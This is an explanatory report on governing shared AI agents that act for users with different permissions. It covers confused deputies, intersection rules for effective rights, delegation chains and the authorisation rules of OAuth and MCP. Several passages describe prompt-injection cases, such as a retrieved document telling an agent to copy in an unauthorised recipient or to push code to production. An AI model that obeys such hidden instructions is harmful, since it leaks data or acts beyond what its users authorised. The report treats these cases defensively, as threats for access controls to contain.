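# Governing AI agents that act for many users with different permissions

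## Who an AI agent acts for, and whose permissions it uses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software does it, such as by opening a record, sending a message or changing a file. Companies increasingly run shared agents that take requests from several people, often in a chat channel that a whole team reads. Those people rarely have the same permissions. For example, an HR manager may be allowed to open salary records that an engineer can't. If both give orders to the same agent, the company has to decide whose permissions the agent uses for each request, and how anyone can later find out who was behind an action.

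Definitions of "agent" differ more in wording than in substance. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* lists four parts: a model that makes the decisions, a loop that feeds the model information and acts on its reasoning until it reaches the goal or a stopping point, a memory, and tools such as web search or database access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a cycle in which the system takes in instructions, collects further material from other systems based on those instructions, processes the results, may take action, and responds. The paper does not cover models that can draw only on their training data.

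Access control for software is decades old, and much of it applies to agents, but agents add uncertainty when someone gives them authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, contrasts agents with ordinary applications, where clicking a button leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may receive a forwarded email thread and a one-line instruction, and must infer from them both the task and how much authority it has. The plan is usually unfinished at that point too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that an agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results.

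### Principals, permissions and tokens

A principal is a person, agent or service that can have permissions and be held responsible for an action. A permission is one operation that a policy allows, such as reading payroll records. Zhou and Zhang distinguish permissions from grants and approvals. A grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, while an approval is a person's agreement to one sensitive step. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish the tools an agent is able to call from those it is allowed to call, so an agent can have a payroll tool on its list without being allowed to use it.

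Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. South points out that when an agent works for a user, the service must authenticate both the software making the call and the person who delegated the task. A service that checks only the software cannot identify the person, and it is just as common for services to check only the person.

Companies usually assign permissions by role, so everyone in HR gets the same set. This saves work, but the sets tend to grow over the years. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, lists broad role-based rights among the problems that identity specialists have long tried and failed to solve. It predicts that agents will make these problems worse, because an agent works faster than a person and will try several routes to a goal.

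The usual remedy is least privilege, which means a principal should hold no more permissions than its task needs. This is hard to apply to agents because nobody can fully predict their actions at deployment, and Booth and colleagues list how to set the minimum as an open question. Zhou and Zhang illustrate a further difficulty with an agent that has to write a report. It could process the approved records locally, or it could pull a wider dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, even though the report can be written without the wider dataset or the outside service. Limiting an agent's permissions to those its chosen plan requires can therefore still leave it with more than the task needs.

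Software has long had its own logins, called service accounts. A nightly backup job might use one. OAuth is the dominant standard for access that someone grants to an outside program. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lets a program obtain limited access either on behalf of the person who controls the resource or on its own behalf. Arrangements for AI agents still fall into these two categories.

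OAuth works through access tokens, short-lived digital credentials that a service accepts as proof of granted access. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, illustrates this with a photo printing service. A user wants prints of private photos without giving the printing service a password. The user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for the photos. Each token has a scope, which specifies the kinds of operation it allows. For example, a token with a payroll-read scope lets its holder view payroll but not change anything.

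The scope is one of several limits on what an agent can do. Suppose an agent holds a payroll-write scope but is working for someone who may only read payroll. If the payroll system checks the person's permissions as well as the agent's token, the agent can only read. An agent's effective permissions are what it can do in a given request after every limit applies, and most disputes about agent access are about these.

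Agents reach services through connectors, whose common standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom code that each new data source used to require. An MCP server sits between the agent and a service, and gives the agent material to read and functions to call. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP originally had no authentication. It now builds on OAuth, but its rules cover only the connection from the agent's side to the MCP server. They don't cover how that server gets access to the payroll system behind it, and South found that companies often wrote their own code for this.

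Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats instructions hidden in material it reads as orders. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent is allowed to send a summary to Alice, but a document it retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob, and nobody with authority over the summary has approved sending it to him.

### One assistant and three colleagues

Maya works in HR, Daniel is an engineer and Priya works in finance. They share one assistant, which can connect to payroll, the code repository and the ledger. Each of these services has a read right and a write right.

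| | Payroll | Code | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (HR) | read, write | none | read |
| Daniel (engineer) | none | read, write | read |
| Priya (finance) | read | none | read, write |

The only right all three hold is to read the ledger. Whether any other request is acceptable depends on who makes it. For example, Maya or Priya may ask to see the March salaries, but Daniel may not.

An agent has to account for its recipients, the people who will see its output, as well as the person asking. If Priya asks for the March salaries in a channel that Daniel reads, the assistant's answer shows him payroll data, although he asked for nothing and his own permissions never changed. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of its recipients, which is sound advice but awkward to follow in a busy channel.

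### Three ways to give the assistant access

The quickest arrangement is a shared service account. The company creates a login for the assistant in each of the three services, and the assistant uses those logins for every request. These rights are per-agent permissions, which stay the same whoever is asking. The arrangement is simple and works even when nobody is logged in, but it causes problems when users have different permissions. To do everything that Maya, Daniel and Priya can do, the assistant needs all six rights, and then only the model's judgement prevents Daniel from reaching the salaries through it. A program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy, an old problem in computer security. The payroll log also shows the same login for every request. Static keys add a further weakness because, as NIST notes, a key doesn't identify who presents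 it, and anyone who obtains it can use it. Microsoft advises against using its ordinary service accounts for agents because they have no enforced sponsor and no audit entries that mark the actor as an agent.

With on-behalf-of access, the assistant uses each service with authority delegated by a particular user. If Daniel asks for salaries he isn't allowed to see, the payroll service rejects the assistant's request. A shared login could not apply each user's limits this way. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, documentation for a permission-checking system, distinguishes acting "on behalf of" a user from acting "as" the user. An assistant that logs in with Daniel's password is acting as Daniel and looks exactly like him in the logs. A proper on-behalf-of token, which an agent typically gets by exchanging the user's token for a new one, identifies both the user and the agent, so the service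 can record both. Microsoft's *Agent identities* calls the user the token's subject and the agent its actor.

On-behalf-of access works poorly when the user has logged off or when there are several users. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives both as reasons for abandoning it as the basis for Claude Tag, a product that puts the Claude model into shared channels in Slack, a workplace chat program. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager debug a fault together, no one person's permissions are right for the whole task.

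An agent can also disclose information to recipients who lack permission to see it. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent discloses salaries when answering questions in a chat channel, because it is working under the officer's permissions. In October 2025 he found no popular protocol that supported shared agents. As described in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the authorisation changes in MCP's July 2026 release mainly concern how to tell which authority issued a credential and how to keep long tasks authorised, and do not address shared agents.

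An agent identity is an account separate from any user's, under which a company authorises and logs the agent's actions. It can look much like a service account, and in Claude Tag it consists largely of service accounts, but it is managed differently. Microsoft, for example, designed its version for agents that may exist for minutes, or that a company may create and destroy thousands of times a day. It also records a human sponsor for agents that employees build in Copilot Studio. An agent identity correctly attributes actions to the agent and keeps working after users log off, and an administrator can end the agent's access everywhere at once by revoking it.

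Unless something else is added, this design loses the link to the person asking. Anthropic's *Agent identity* states that what Claude can do in a Claude Tag channel "never changes based on who asked." A member who has no access to a code repository can have Claude read it for them if the channel's settings allow it. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary, and points out that administrators can fit each channel's settings to its least-privileged member. That works when each senior person has all the permissions of a junior one and more. Maya, Daniel and Priya have no least-privileged member among them, and applying the advice strictly would leave their assistant with only read access to the ledger.

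Some products already combine these arrangements. An agent identity at Microsoft can use rights that an administrator gave it directly or rights that a user delegated to it. Claude Tag runs as the user in direct messages and as itself in channels. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a shared channel could never give access to someone's private documents, because Claude used no personal credentials there. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* describes a later change that lets Claude use a requester's connectors for that person's tasks in a channel, with the requester's approval. The June argument no longer covers those tasks, and the protection now depends on how well approval and review work. Anthropic has also announced plans for a check that lets Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions allow it, which is a form of this report's intersection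 rule.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A formal argument can prove that an arrangement must fail for any group of users with different permissions, however good the model is, but it can't establish how often such failures happen in practice or how much damage they do. Technical standards define what a well-built system can represent, such as whether a token can identify both a user and an agent, but a company can adopt all of them and still give its agents administrator credentials.

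Experiments on models measure how often a particular model respects permissions that it has read in its instructions. Their results go out of date quickly because models are soon replaced. Experiments on enforcement systems test checks that run outside the model. These results should last longer, though a check can stop only the actions that pass through it. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may leave its excess permissions unused in a normal run, so a test that counts only bad outcomes would rate a dangerous set-up as safe. Both kinds of experiment can miss this problem. Zhou and Zhang want evaluators to also examine which unauthorised effects remain possible.

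Tests of deployed products come closer to real use. They can prove that a flaw existed in one version on one date. A vendor's description of its own product is weaker evidence because it mostly reflects what the designers intended. Surveys record what organisations believe about their agents' access, which may be inaccurate if nobody has kept an inventory. Incidents prove that a failure can happen and often reveal the missing check, but incident reports don't include a count of the agents that ran safely, and companies choose much of what they disclose.

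Official guidance sets out what the people responsible for defence recommend and worry about, but it provides no measurements, and some of it is still at the consultation stage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, treats privilege and accountability as separate classes of risk. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to handle authority in "on behalf of" cases. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, when the combination may be more sensitive than any of its parts.

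## The formal case against one fixed permission set for many users

Designers of shared computers were working on this problem fifty years before companies had AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes machines that many people used at once and that held data some of them should not see. In one example, an airline's reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list. The airline might keep that list from reservation clerks so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

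Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles, of which least privilege is the best known. Two others matter as much for a shared agent. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, which is possible only if the system can reliably identify the source of each request. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that users share, because anything shared can carry information from one user to another. An assistant with one memory and one set of logins for a whole team goes against this principle. But Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review and may be fine, so the case against fixed permissions needs an account of what goes wrong.

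### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard account, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record which language features customers used. The directory also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging text.

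The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some applications needed more than two authorities.

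Hardy traced the fault to a program that held authority from two sources and had "no way to keep them apart". The code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. The same can happen with a shared assistant. An administrator who connects it to payroll for Maya also changes what Daniel's requests can do, although nobody has edited the assistant or changed Daniel's permissions.

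Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request, and the compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not name it as the output file. Hardy thought a system had to be built on capabilities from the start, and warned that adding them to older mechanisms could combine the drawbacks of both. Companies that add agents to existing payroll and code systems rarely have that choice, but they can still keep the user's authority separate from the agent's own.

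### One principal acting for another

To keep them apart, a service needs a way to express that a request comes from one principal through another. Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation and the University of Edinburgh developed a logic for this. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1992) sets out the logic, and *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1991) presents it with less algebra and describes a working system.

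The basic relation is "speaks for". B speaks for A if, whenever B makes a statement, others may treat A as having made it. An encryption key speaks for its owner. If the assistant spoke for Daniel, every service would treat its requests as his, which is too much power for one errand. The logic therefore has two weaker forms. "B quoting A" means that B reports a request from A, though B could be mistaken or lying. "B for A" means that B acts for A and that A has delegated to B.

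An assistant that sends the payroll service a request with a field reading "user: Maya" is only quoting her, and the service has to rely on the assistant to fill in that field correctly. If the assistant also presents proof that Maya delegated the task, the service can treat the request as coming from "the assistant for Maya" and apply rules written for that combination. Access tokens can carry this pair of identities today. In Lampson and colleagues' version, A (here, Maya) first delegates and B (the assistant) then accepts, because both contribute to what "B for A" later requests and so "both must consent". Each delegation expired after a short time, such as 30 minutes, and B then had to ask A to renew it.

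A service that receives both the user's and the machine's identities can base its decision on both. Abadi and colleagues describe a file server that refuses requests from a workstation known to be malicious, even when a legitimate user is logged on there. The server may also give a trusted machine access that its user lacks. For example, it might let the machine read a program that the user may run but not inspect, trusting the machine not to reveal the program's contents. The logic can express either policy without prescribing one. Abadi and colleagues concluded that the meaning of delegation is "purely conventional", a matter of agreement between those who write the access lists and those who give and receive authority. The general calculus is also undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question posed in it, although they identified restricted kinds of access question that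 a program can answer.

### Why no fixed set works

When permissions are set per agent, access decisions don't depend on which user is asking. Let R(u) be the rights that user u holds, and N(u) the rights u needs the agent to use, which are some or all of R(u). The agent has one fixed set of rights, F. If nothing checks a request against the permissions of the person who made it, then in the worst case anyone who can give the agent orders can get it to use any right in F.

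F serves everyone only if it contains every user's needs:

N(1) ∪ N(2) ∪ … ∪ N(n) ⊆ F

F gives nobody new power only if it lies inside the rights that all users share:

F ⊆ R(1) ∩ R(2) ∩ … ∩ R(n)

Both conditions can hold only if every user is permitted to do everything that any user needs. If Maya, Daniel and Priya used their assistant only to read the ledger, a fixed set would work. But if Maya wants help with payroll, which requires a right that another user lacks, no choice of F meets both conditions.

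Suppose each of the three users needs the assistant for everything they are allowed to do. Each holds three rights, so there are nine legitimate user-right pairs. For each right, the table shows how many of those pairs the assistant would serve if the company gave it that right, and how many pairs this would create that nobody granted.

| Right given to the assistant | Who holds it already | Legitimate pairs served | New pairs created |
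|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger read | all three | 3 | 0 |
| Payroll read | Maya, Priya | 2 | 1 |
| Payroll write | Maya | 1 | 2 |
| Ledger write | Priya | 1 | 2 |
| Code read | Daniel | 1 | 2 |
| Code write | Daniel | 1 | 2 |
| All six | | 9 | 9 |

The union of their rights is all six. It serves all nine legitimate pairs and creates nine new ones, so nobody granted half of what people could do through the assistant. The intersection is the single right to read the ledger, which serves three of the nine pairs and creates no new ones. A company could also choose something in between, such as ledger read plus payroll read, which serves five pairs and creates one new one. But counting pairs doesn't measure how much each one matters, and this new pair lets Daniel read everyone's salary.

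The argument applies however good the model is, provided that nothing checks whether each user is allowed the access they request. A model that always refused Daniel access to payroll would be doing that check itself, and whether models can do this reliably has to be tested experimentally.

Smaller groups ease the conflict. Splitting a group never makes it worse, because adding a person can never shrink the union of the group's rights or enlarge their intersection. Suppose Maya and Priya share one assistant and Daniel has another, which holds exactly his three rights. If the shared assistant holds the union of Maya's and Priya's rights, Maya could write to the ledger and Priya to payroll, which makes two new pairs, down from nine. If it holds only the intersection, the two assistants together serve seven of the nine legitimate pairs, up from three. Products that set permissions separately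 for each channel rely on this effect. It works best when the people in a channel have nearly the same rights, and poorly when the channel is meant to bring different departments together.

### The intersection rule

The conflict disappears if the agent's rights may depend on who is asking. Let A be a ceiling that an administrator sets for the agent. Under the intersection rule, the rights available for a request from user u are

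E(u) = R(u) ∩ A

E(u) always lies inside R(u), so nobody gains a right through the agent, however high the ceiling is. If the ceiling includes every right that users need, as it does when it contains all six, the assistant serves all nine legitimate pairs and creates no new ones. The administrator can also choose a lower ceiling. Without payroll write, Maya could still read payroll through the assistant but would have to make changes by hand.

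A limit for the task, T, fits into the same formula:

E(u, task) = R(u) ∩ A ∩ T

If Maya asks for a summary of March payroll, T needs to contain only payroll read. This limit matters because the plain intersection rule protects Maya's colleagues from her assistant but does little to protect Maya. She is allowed to change salaries, so under that rule an instruction hidden in a document the assistant reads for her could change them too. The task limit prevents this. OpenFGA has a modelling guide for limits of this kind, which restrict an agent to one task or session.

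The rule would break Hardy's compiler if it applied to every operation. The compiler had to write a statistics file that customers had no right to write, so the intersection of its rights with theirs would have excluded that file. A workplace agent may likewise have to add to an audit log that Daniel must never be able to edit. Or the company may want to let everyone ask for a department's average salary but let only HR see individual salaries. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed that case under the name "protected subsystems", meaning programs that have sole access to some data and release it only in approved forms. The agent needs its own authority for such duties. The company can grant that authority safely if ordinary code sets what the agent may do with it and a user can't redirect it by naming a different file.

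### Who will read the answer

So far the rule covers the requester but not the recipients. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) adds a requester to South's case of the finance chief's agent. A junior analyst asks in the channel about the third-quarter compensation budget, and the agent, logged in with the chief's credentials, retrieves the executive salary schedule along with the budget.

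A check on the analyst's own permissions would have stopped that. But suppose the finance chief had asked the same question in the same channel. Then only a check on the recipients would help. For anything the agent discloses, the formula needs a further term, the rights shared by all the recipients:

D = R(u) ∩ A ∩ T ∩ R(recipient 1) ∩ … ∩ R(recipient k)

If Maya asks for the March salaries in a channel that Daniel also reads, D excludes payroll read because Daniel lacks that right, so the assistant may not post the answer there. It may send her the answer in a private message or post it in a channel that only she and Priya read. The recipients rule applies only to what the assistant reveals, so Maya can still order a payroll correction from the team channel, provided the assistant replies with something like "done" without giving the new figure.

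When the assistant posts in a channel that all three colleagues read, it can disclose only what the right to read the ledger covers, as under the fixed set. The intersection rule avoids the conflict when each request has one requester, but a message in a channel has many readers. To share more, the company has to send the answer elsewhere or have someone with authority over payroll approve its release. South thought that finer-grained authorisation could help, though it would add complexity.

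Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity software company Okta, argues for working out the overlap in users' permissions before the agent retrieves anything. Okta has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound. Salaries that the agent never fetched can't leak through a careless summary, whereas a filter that scans finished answers has to recognise every form a salary might take. However, limiting retrieval doesn't account for later changes in who can read the answer. Someone who joins the channel next month may be able to scroll back to today's answer.

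Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information" and found it rare and incomplete in the systems of their day. One system that attempted it, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything that went into a file and labelled the output with the highest level found. An equivalent agent would send an answer drawn from payroll and the ledger only to people who may read both. This is safe but imprecise, because Daniel could not read any part of a long report that used one payroll figure.

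### Keeping the number of rules down

The intersection rule also greatly reduces administration. A company with 200 agents, 40 services and 3,000 users has 200 × 40 = 8,000 limits to maintain if it sets one for each agent at each service. If it instead lists what each agent may do at each service for each user, it has 8,000 × 3,000 = 24 million entries to maintain. The rule makes those entries unnecessary because a program can work out any of them from the agent's limit and the user's existing permissions when a request arrives.

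Permissions are also easier to change. When Daniel moves to another team, the company updates his permissions, as it would have to do anyway, and every agent's effective permissions for him change too. In the table of 24 million entries, someone would have to revisit 8,000 for him alone. OpenFGA similarly recommends that companies delegate permissions to agents and avoid copying them.

### Chains of agents

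Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. A coding assistant might pass the specification to one agent that reads documents and the programming to another. The principle for such chains is attenuation, under which authority can shrink at each step but never grow. If P₀ is what the user may do and P₁, P₂ and so on are what successive agents may do for that user, then

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

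If each agent's limit joins the intersection as the task passes from one agent to the next, the intersection rule automatically stops an agent that may write to the ledger for Priya from doing so for Maya. This holds however many other agents stand between Maya and that agent.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, worked out a full model of delegation for such chains at Huawei's research centre in Germany. Their paper, from June 2026, distinguishes six kinds of delegation. A full delegation passes on everything. The others restrict it to certain actions or resources, to stated conditions, to a number of onward steps, to a period of time, or to cases where several people have approved it. Permissions live in a graph whose links record facts such as "Bob may view this folder" and "Bob has delegated to this agent". The graph also has areas of work, for example an engineering department,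 each with its folders and the agents active there. (Ibrahim and Li call these areas "scopes", which have nothing to do with the scope on an access token.)

An agent may view a folder if it meets two conditions. It must have an active session in the folder's area or in a larger area that contains it, and a chain of delegations must lead to the agent from a person who may view the folder. Suppose Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering area. The agent can open the folder until the delegation expires at the end of the hour.

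Ibrahim and Li designed the model to sit on top of a company's existing permissions. For a right r on an object o,

new holders of r = existing holders of r ∪ (agents active in o's area ∩ agents delegated from existing holders of r)

The first proven result is that this leaves every existing user's access unchanged. The main theorem is that whenever the system grants an agent access, there is a human who holds the right, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that human to the agent, and an active session in the correct area. Agents are a new type of principal, so they can't be among the existing holders, and any access they have must come from the bracketed part of the formula. That part requires membership of two sets, one of which guarantees the session and the other the human and the chain. An agent therefore loses access once no such human remains.

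These results depend on six assumptions, including that the new agents don't overlap with existing principals, that every chain starts from a human who holds the original right, and that the permission rules contain no circular definitions. If agents' permissions on a company folder extend to its subfolders, people's permissions must too. An administrator could check most of these assumptions when setting the system up.

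For a shared agent, the theorem guarantees only that some authorised person delegated to the agent, and that person need not be the one asking. Suppose Maya and Daniel have both delegated to the assistant, which has a session in an area that includes payroll. If Daniel asks for the salaries, Maya's permission and delegation are enough for the check to succeed. Ibrahim and Li describe a session as belonging to a specific delegation, but their published rules record only which agent the session belongs to, and the check doesn't consider who is asking. If Maya cancelled her delegation, the assistant could still read payroll as long as another authorised user, such as Priya, had a delegation in place. A company could fix both problems by registering a separate agent for each user, or by also checking the requester's own permissions. The second option brings back the intersection rule.

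To prove attenuation, meaning that each delegation is narrower than the one before it, a system needs to know which permissions count as narrower. Ibrahim and Li also leave that to the policy designer. The comparison is easy for a folder inside another folder, but it is harder to say whether "edit the budget" is narrower than "read all financial records".

Ibrahim and Li measured how much their additions slow down permission checks, using generated data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The 13 test cases went up to about 786,000 recorded relations, and each run had 1,000 operations. The median check took between 1.00 and 1.32 times as long as without the additions and stayed under 7 milliseconds. The mean rose more, to as much as 2.20 times, which suggests that a minority of checks in the larger cases were much slower. Writes may explain some of that rise, because the runs with agents included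 one write for every four checks and the baseline runs had none. The delay is small compared with the time a language model takes to answer. However, the tests used tidy synthetic data and measured only speed, not whether the checks stop an attack.

The model depends on a central graph that every check can reach. Systems that let agents narrow their own credentials without contacting a central server avoid that dependence, but they make access harder to withdraw. South calls revocation down a chain of such credentials largely unsolved. As a stopgap, he suggests giving each credential a fixed number of uses, which limits the harm if revocation is delayed.

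### Plans, translations and shared limits

Even a correct set of permissions leaves the agent a choice of how to use them. Zhou and Zhang turned their example of the report that needed no outside service into a condition on planning. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should choose one for which

permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions the user has granted

If no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. If several plans qualify, the least intrusive one isn't always obvious. One plan might read sensitive files on the company's own machines while another sends less sensitive data outside the company, and which is better depends on the company's policy. The condition also requires someone to decide what counts as "well enough", because a proof can't determine that.

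Zhou and Zhang's second condition concerns limits that get lost on the way to the service. A user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, and then issues a credential that says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine and would deliver the summary to Bob just as readily. Every component has done its job, but the limit on the recipient has disappeared. To rule this out, Zhou and Zhang require that

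effects the controls allow, described in the policy's terms ⊆ effects the policy permits

A program can check this condition, but the requirements are demanding. The policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects must be written in a restricted formal language. The descriptions may overstate what a tool can do but must never understate it, and the agent must have no way around the controls. The descriptions are the weak point because they can become outdated. If a tool's maker starts forwarding data to an outside company, the tool may keep the same name and inputs, and a check based on last month's description would still pass. The condition also doesn't require the system to allow permitted actions, so a system that blocked everything would meet it.

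Attenuation has a similar weakness, because it limits each branch of a chain separately. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Neither has more authority than the agent above it, and each stays within its limit, yet together they can buy two. Inspecting any single agent or request would not reveal the problem, because the user's one-item limit applies to the whole task.

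The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before buying. The system checks what is left and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both reserve the last item. Databases have worked this way for decades. Agents complicate it when a purchase times out and nobody knows whether it went through. Ordinary software would retry with the same identifier, and the shop could recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead change its plan, split the order or try another shop, and then the identifiers no longer match. Zhou and Zhang would count the item as possibly bought until the first shop reports what happened. Withdrawing the user's authorisation at that point blocks a retry but doesn't cancel an order the shop has already accepted.

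### What has to hold outside the proofs

All of these results assume every action passes through a check. Ibrahim and Li make this assumption explicit when they discuss a design document containing a hidden order to push code into production. The order may influence an agent that reads the document, but it can't give the agent access to the repository as long as the agent's attempts go through the permission system. If someone has left a repository password in a file the agent can open, the proof no longer applies.

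The proofs also take R(u) as given. If Daniel kept payroll access from a job he left two years ago, the intersection rule will let him use it through the assistant, which will probably find payroll records faster than he could by hand. The rules control access to records, but some secrets can be worked out from records that anyone may read. Daniel might pass every check and still estimate a colleague's raise by comparing two versions of the departmental budget in the ledger.

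Saltzer and Schroeder noted that preventing all unauthorised use of a system is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated." They worried most about mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat, because these can give people false confidence in the rest of the system.

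## How a user's authority is passed to each service

The intersection rule works only if each request to the payroll service identifies the assistant as the sender and Maya as the user it is acting for. Existing standards can carry both facts, but they leave some of the most important checks to whoever builds the service. Suppose Maya sends the assistant a private message asking for a summary of the March salaries.

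### One request, from sign-in to log

Maya first signs in through the company's identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins. The provider gives the assistant an identity token, a signed statement of who she is. Payroll shouldn't accept this token, because the provider issued it for the assistant alone. The assistant must also prove its identity with its own credential. Otherwise, any program that obtained Maya's token could claim to be working for her. If the request arrives through a chat program, the assistant must match the chat account to the right employee. If it picks the wrong one, every later service receives a correctly signed statement that names the wrong user.

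In the usual OAuth flow, the assistant next asks for Maya's consent by sending her browser to payroll's authorisation server, which issues tokens for payroll. A page there names the assistant and the scopes it is requesting, and Maya accepts or refuses. If she accepts, the server returns a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. The scopes she approved may cover many later requests as well as this summary.

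The assistant holds a token that represents Maya's authority, and it can use token exchange to get one that also identifies the assistant. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined this procedure, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The assistant sends the authorisation server Maya's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and states which service it wants to call and with which scope. Maya's token may include a field that names who may act for her, and the server can turn away anyone else. Otherwise it issues a new token. Without its signature, the token might look like this:

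```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "team-assistant" },
  "aud": "payroll",
  "scope": "payroll-read",
  "jti": "7f3c91",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634300
}
```

The subject field, *sub*, identifies Maya, and the actor field, *act*, identifies the assistant. The audience field, *aud*, names the one service that should accept the token. In OAuth, "audience" always means a service, not the people who read an answer. The *jti* field is the token's serial number. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, which are five minutes apart in this token.

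RFC 8693 also covers impersonation, in which the new token has no actor field and looks exactly like one that Maya obtained herself. A company can therefore fully comply with the standard and keep no record of the agent. When a vendor advertises support for token exchange, the buyer still has to ask which form it uses.

The payroll service now verifies the token's signature, confirms that the token names payroll and hasn't expired, and checks for the payroll-read scope. It must then look up whether Maya may read the March salaries and whether the company has set stricter limits on the assistant. OAuth leaves that lookup to the service. An authorisation server could issue the same scope for Daniel, and if payroll skipped the lookup, he would get the salaries with a valid token.

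Finally, payroll logs that at 09:00:12 the assistant, acting for Maya, read the March salaries under token 7f3c91. This entry doesn't include what Maya asked for, so the assistant has to keep her request in its own log, where the token's serial number can connect the two records.

The assistant could skip most of these steps by forwarding Maya's full session token, the credential she receives when she signs in. This is easier to build, but the session token also lets its holder change salaries and read the ledger. A malicious ledger connector could use the token to change salaries as Maya. If the connector writes incoming tokens to a log file, anyone who reads that file could do the same. Every service would record only her name, and the company could not cut off the assistant without also signing her out. Agents that operate a web browser raise much the same problem. South points out that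 they work through the user's own screen and bypass the controls on services' interfaces for programs.

### Tokens for one service at a time

MCP's rules are largely designed to prevent that kind of token reuse. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its 28 July 2026 revision, requires an agent to name the MCP server it wants to reach, both when it asks for authorisation and when it collects the token. The server must reject tokens meant for any other service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server needing data from another system must use a separate token from that system's authorisation server, and must never pass on the one it received. Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) describes the July revision as a response to past failures of this kind, including confused deputies.

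Maya's summary therefore needs two tokens. One lets the assistant call payroll's MCP server, and the other lets that server call the payroll system behind it. If the first token is stolen, it can't be used to access the ledger. However, the second token may not identify Maya, because the MCP server may obtain it with its own service account. The MCP server would then have to check her permissions itself.

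Authorisation in MCP is also optional. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the agent should take its credentials from its environment, for example from a key in a settings file, instead of following these rules. Everyone who uses that agent then uses the same key. Tying a token to one service also works only if the authorisation server supports it. The agent must name the service either way, but some authorisation servers may ignore the name.

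Scopes can grow during a session. If the assistant's token doesn't cover an operation, the MCP server should refuse the call and list the scopes that the operation needs. The assistant can then request a new token, a procedure called step-up authorisation. To keep the access it already had, it asks for

scopes in next request = all scopes requested so far ∪ scopes listed in the refusal

Suppose Maya gets her summary and then asks the assistant to correct one salary. The assistant's token now covers both reading and writing, so if she asks for another summary, the assistant will produce it with a token that can also change salaries. The Model Context Protocol rules recommend least privilege, but accumulating scopes this way works against a task limit, which would drop the write scope once the correction was complete. A builder can avoid the problem by using a separate token for each task.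 A shared assistant must also track each user's accumulated scopes separately, or its next request for Daniel will include scopes that Maya needed.

If a server's first refusal lists no scopes, the agent defaults to requesting every scope that the server publishes. The published list should therefore contain only the minimum scopes for basic use.

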